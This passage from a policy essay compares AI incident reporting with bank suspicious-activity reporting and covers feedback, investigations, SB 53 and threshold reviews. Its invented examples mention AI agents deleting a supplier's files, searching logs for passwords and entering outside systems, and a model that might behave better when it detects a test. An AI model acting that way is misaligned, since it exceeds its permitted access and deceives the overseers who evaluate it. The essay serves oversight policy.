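Feedback to individual banks shows much less sign of improvement. FinCEN gives awards to investigators for cases that made good use of bank reports, and it writes to the institutions whose reports contributed to the nominated cases. In fiscal 2025, reports from 1,414 institutions contributed to 37 nominated cases. Even if all 1,414 got a letter, they would be about one in 240 of the institutions that file reports. GAO has closed its 2019 recommendation on feedback to individual institutions as implemented, partly because FinCEN planned a new liaison office. In August 2022, that office had no extra money or new staff.

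None of the three countries that GAO compared with the United States (Britain, Canada and Australia) publishes comprehensive statistics linking reports to legal outcomes either.

### Answers to the company that reported

An AI agency could do better than FinCEN because it would have fewer reports to grade. The earlier estimate for near misses was 415 reports a year, which would take about 104 hours to grade at 15 minutes each. At the same rate, FinCEN would need more than 600 full-time staff to grade 4.8 million SARs. It could instead grade a random sample of 400 reports from a large bank to estimate the share that were useful to within about five percentage points.

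SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but the reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, does not require the office to reply. A useful reply would come in stages, as the reports do. The company should get a receipt and the name of an official on the same day, and any questions within a few days. It could get a grade within a month and learn the outcome when the agency closes the case.

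In the invented case of Tarn Data, the supplier whose files an AI agent deleted, the final reply might read: "We warned the testing tool's other users on March 6. Two of them found passwords in their logs. You named the tool only in the last lines of your first report, so please put this kind of detail at the top next time." An official could write this in five minutes, and it would improve the company's later reports. It would also show the engineers that somebody had read their account, which would give them a reason to write the next one as candidly.

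Replies about misuse reports need more care. If the police told a chatbot company that they were investigating a particular user, the company might alert the suspect by closing the account. The police would also be sharing private information about someone who may have done nothing wrong. Giving the company only totals avoids most of these problems. Suppose the police told a company that, of its last 60 referrals, 20 had been urgent, 25 had concerned harmless people and 15 had not contained enough information to identify anyone. The company would learn that it should send better identifying details and that its reviewers were right to worry about at least a third of the cases. Without such figures, it can only guess whether its test for calling the police is too strict or too loose.

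### Lessons for other companies

The British unit publishes booklets of case studies and an online magazine with news and summaries of cases in which SARs helped. In a survey of institutions that file reports, 30 percent of respondents had read a recent publication, and 77 percent of those readers, or about 23 percent of all respondents, found it useful. Australia's Fintel Alliance goes further by putting analysts from government and private companies in the same office, and has produced 243 intelligence products for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. FinCEN issued 12 public alerts, notices, advisories and trend analyses in fiscal 2025, on subjects such as fentanyl and Iranian oil smuggling.

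AI developers need warnings faster than most banks do, because one flaw in a shared tool can expose all of them on the same day. California's yearly summary will not meet that need. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An incident from February would therefore not appear for about eleven months, and then possibly only as part of a total.

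SB 53's high threshold makes this worse. The state did not count even the Hugging Face hack, so the first summary could be nearly empty, and readers won't know whether the models were safe, the definition was too narrow or companies failed to report incidents. The office could make a short summary more informative by adding how many reports it received from the public, how many it judged to be outside the law's scope, and how long it took to answer.

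It could also describe causes without identifying companies. For example, "In three incidents, agents used passwords that a testing tool had written into its logs, and developers should search their own logs for passwords" gives engineers something to check, which "One incident of unauthorised access" does not. A warning like that should go out within days and be recorded later in the yearly summary.

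In the federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to notify the government and share information publicly. They also call for after-action reports, which Hoefer expects to be useful well beyond the original incident. A collection of these reports could show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Evaluators would then have real behaviour to test for, and insurers would know which controls reduce risk. These benefits depend on companies volunteering information and on somebody analysing it. NIST still lists the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

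The leading developers already exchange some warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) describes their agreement to do so as limited to risks to national security and public safety, and says the details of its use are unclear. A private exchange can be quick, but a hospital or small developer outside the group may never hear the warning, and outsiders cannot check whether the members act on it.

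### Investigations and repairs

A company investigating its own incident tends to stop at the cause that is easiest to fix. In the Tarn case, the company might blame the engineer who closed the alarm. An outside investigator might find that the same monitor had raised 400 false alarms that week, so almost anyone would have closed this one.

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Voluntary investigations of some recent incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, produced concrete lessons but were too limited to resolve important questions. EU law does not require external investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. CSET has proposed a permanent agency with an independent board that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations based on the evidence.

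The main objection to a permanent board is its cost, since it needs expert staff even in a year without a major incident. A small state could instead hire outside experts for each case. These experts would need a legal right of access to logs and staff, because a company that invites investigators can also decide what they see.

An investigation changes little if nobody checks that the failures it finds are fixed, so GovAI wants developers to make plans for fixing them and governments to follow up. The leaders of the White House's AI task force have warned companies that they will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan.

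Tarn's customer found that its agents had searched for passwords in 6 of 2,100 runs, or 1 in 350. If the company says it has fixed this, the agency could ask it to repeat the same kind of task 1,050 times. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing no password searches would be only about 5 percent. Fifty clean runs would be weak evidence of a fix, because an unrepaired agent would pass that test about 87 percent of the time. Even the longer test could mislead if the model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

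### Changing the rule itself

Feedback should also reach whoever sets the thresholds and designs the form. Data on how reports are used can provide this feedback, as in GAO's study of how often agencies open currency reports. GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports and removing fields that filers rarely use. It also advised clarifying when a bank should combine several people's transactions in one report, because some agencies found large combined reports on unrelated people useless.

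But the threshold is still $10,000, so evidence alone does not change a rule. An AI law should specify who reviews the reporting rules, how often, and what that body can change without new legislation. The updates that California's Department of Technology must recommend each year do not cover SB 53's definition of an incident, so the legislature will have to judge that definition for itself from the yearly summary.

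A review needs only a few measures if officials record them as they handle each report.

| Measure | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share read | Whether a person read the report, not just whether software searched it | More reports than the staff can handle |
| Share leading to action | Whether the agency warned somebody, opened an investigation or required a repair | Reports that arrive too late or lack detail |
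| Share adding something unknown | Whether the reader learned a fact the agency did not have | Reports that only repeat public information |
| Duplicates | Whether the agency already had a report on the same event | Overlapping duties to report |
| Time to first response | Hours or days until an official contacts the company | A slow or badly sorted queue |
| Missed cases | Serious incidents the agency learned of from victims, journalists, whistleblowers or auditors | A threshold that is too high, or companies that stay silent |

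People who use the reports must be asked whether each one told them something they didn't already know. FinCEN asked users of its database whether bank reports had revealed previously unknown information, and 91 percent of those who answered said yes. An investigator could truthfully say yes if only one report in a thousand had done so, so the figure doesn't show how often reports provide new information.

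### A yearly review, worked through

Suppose an agency has collected a year of these figures on three kinds of incident. All the numbers are invented.

| | Agent breaks a rule inside the company | Agent enters outside systems | Chatbot gives dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | Any breach | At least ten systems | Any confirmed case |
| Reports received | 400 | 10 | 1,200 |
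| Reports read | 400 | 10 | 300 |
| Led to action | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Added something unknown | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Duplicates among those read | 40 | 1 | 210 |
| Typical time to first response | 6 days | 1 day | 40 days |
| Missed cases found by other routes | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Decision | Raise the threshold | Lower the threshold | Move to summaries |

Only 8 of the 400 reports about breaches inside companies, or 2 percent, led to action. The agency rereads those eight and finds that in seven of them the agent had run for more than ten minutes before anyone stopped it. Of all 400 reports, 90 describe an agent that ran that long. If the agency raises the reporting threshold to ten minutes, it loses 310 reports, including one that led to action, and the share leading to action rises to about 8 percent.

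Finding no missed cases in this category is weak evidence that none exist, because an event inside a company has no outside victim to report it. The agency should therefore inspect a random sample of 100 newly exempt events in the companies' logs each year. The sample would probably not include the one lost case, but if the share of useful cases among these events rose to 1 in 30, it would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one useful case.

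For agents that enter outside systems, the rule brings in too few reports. Eight of the ten reports led to action, but the agency learned of six other serious incidents from victims and journalists. In five of those, the agent had entered fewer than ten systems, so the company had no duty to report. The agency therefore lowers the threshold from ten systems to one. Based on companies' own counts, this will probably bring in about 50 reports a year. In the sixth case, the company should have reported under the existing rule, so the agency refers that case to its enforcement staff.

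Individual reports about bad medical advice are mostly repetitive, and the agency could read only a quarter of them. Their number still matters, because a sudden rise after a model update would be a warning. The agency therefore asks five companies for quarterly counts, plus a full report whenever somebody dies or a new kind of failure appears. If that produces 30 full reports a year, the agency receives 50 documents in this category instead of 1,200.

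With these changes, the agency would receive about 190 documents a year and could read all of them. This year it received 1,610 and read 710. The changes would add 40 reports in the category where reports were most useful and remove well over a thousand elsewhere, and no single change to a general threshold could have done both.

When the agency changes a definition, it should publish its reasons and let companies object, since it may have misread a small number of cases. It should also count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year. Otherwise, a newspaper could report that AI agents had broken into five times as many systems when only the reporting threshold had changed.

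### When usefulness becomes a target

Officials or companies who are judged on these figures have a reason to improve the figures rather than the reports. An agency can raise the share of reports leading to action by phoning every company and counting each call as an action. If the agency counts arrests, police may feel pressure to arrest people whom a company has reported, even when talking to them would have been enough.

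If a government publicly ranks companies by the share of their reports that prove useful, a company can rise in the ranking while reporting fewer serious events. In the first section's example, a wide filing rule produced reports on 90 of 100 serious events and 999 harmless ones, while a narrow rule produced reports on 50 of each. A company that switches from the wide rule to the narrow one raises its share of useful reports from 8 to 50 percent but stops reporting 40 serious events.

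The count of missed cases is meant to catch this, but an agency can keep the count low by not looking for them. Officials who benefit from favorable figures shouldn't be the only ones who produce them. A second analyst could regrade a random sample of reports without seeing the original grades, and auditors could look for missed cases in companies' logs. The grades should go to each company as advice. If they affected fines or public rankings, companies would soon write reports to please the graders.

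Rare incidents cause a different problem, because a reporting category can look worthless for years before it is needed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that thieves steal the weights of a frontier model. The chance of no theft in five years is then 59 percent. If companies send four reports of suspected theft a year and all are false alarms, the people who review the categories each year will find that none of the reports was useful and recommend dropping the category.

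A better test compares the cost of the reports with the value of one real report. The US government expects to spend $5,700 on each report of a cyber incident at critical infrastructure. At that rate, four reports a year cost $22,800. If the yearly chance of a theft is 10 percent, the category is worth its cost if early warning of a real theft would prevent more than $228,000 of damage. Early warning would almost certainly prevent more than that if the stolen model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack on a hospital.

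The same reasoning could justify any number of reports if nobody checks the cost. If companies had to report every chatbot question that might concern a chemical weapon, and sent 50,000 reports a year, the cost would be $285 million. With the same 10 percent chance of a real case, an early report would have to prevent $2.85 billion of damage to justify that cost. Preventing a large attack might be worth that much, but companies could probably catch the same case for far less under a much narrower definition. The agency should therefore exempt a few rare and dangerous categories from the usual usefulness test, but review how many reports each one produces. In years with few or no real cases, it can stage incidents to check whether a report would arrive and whether anyone would act on it.
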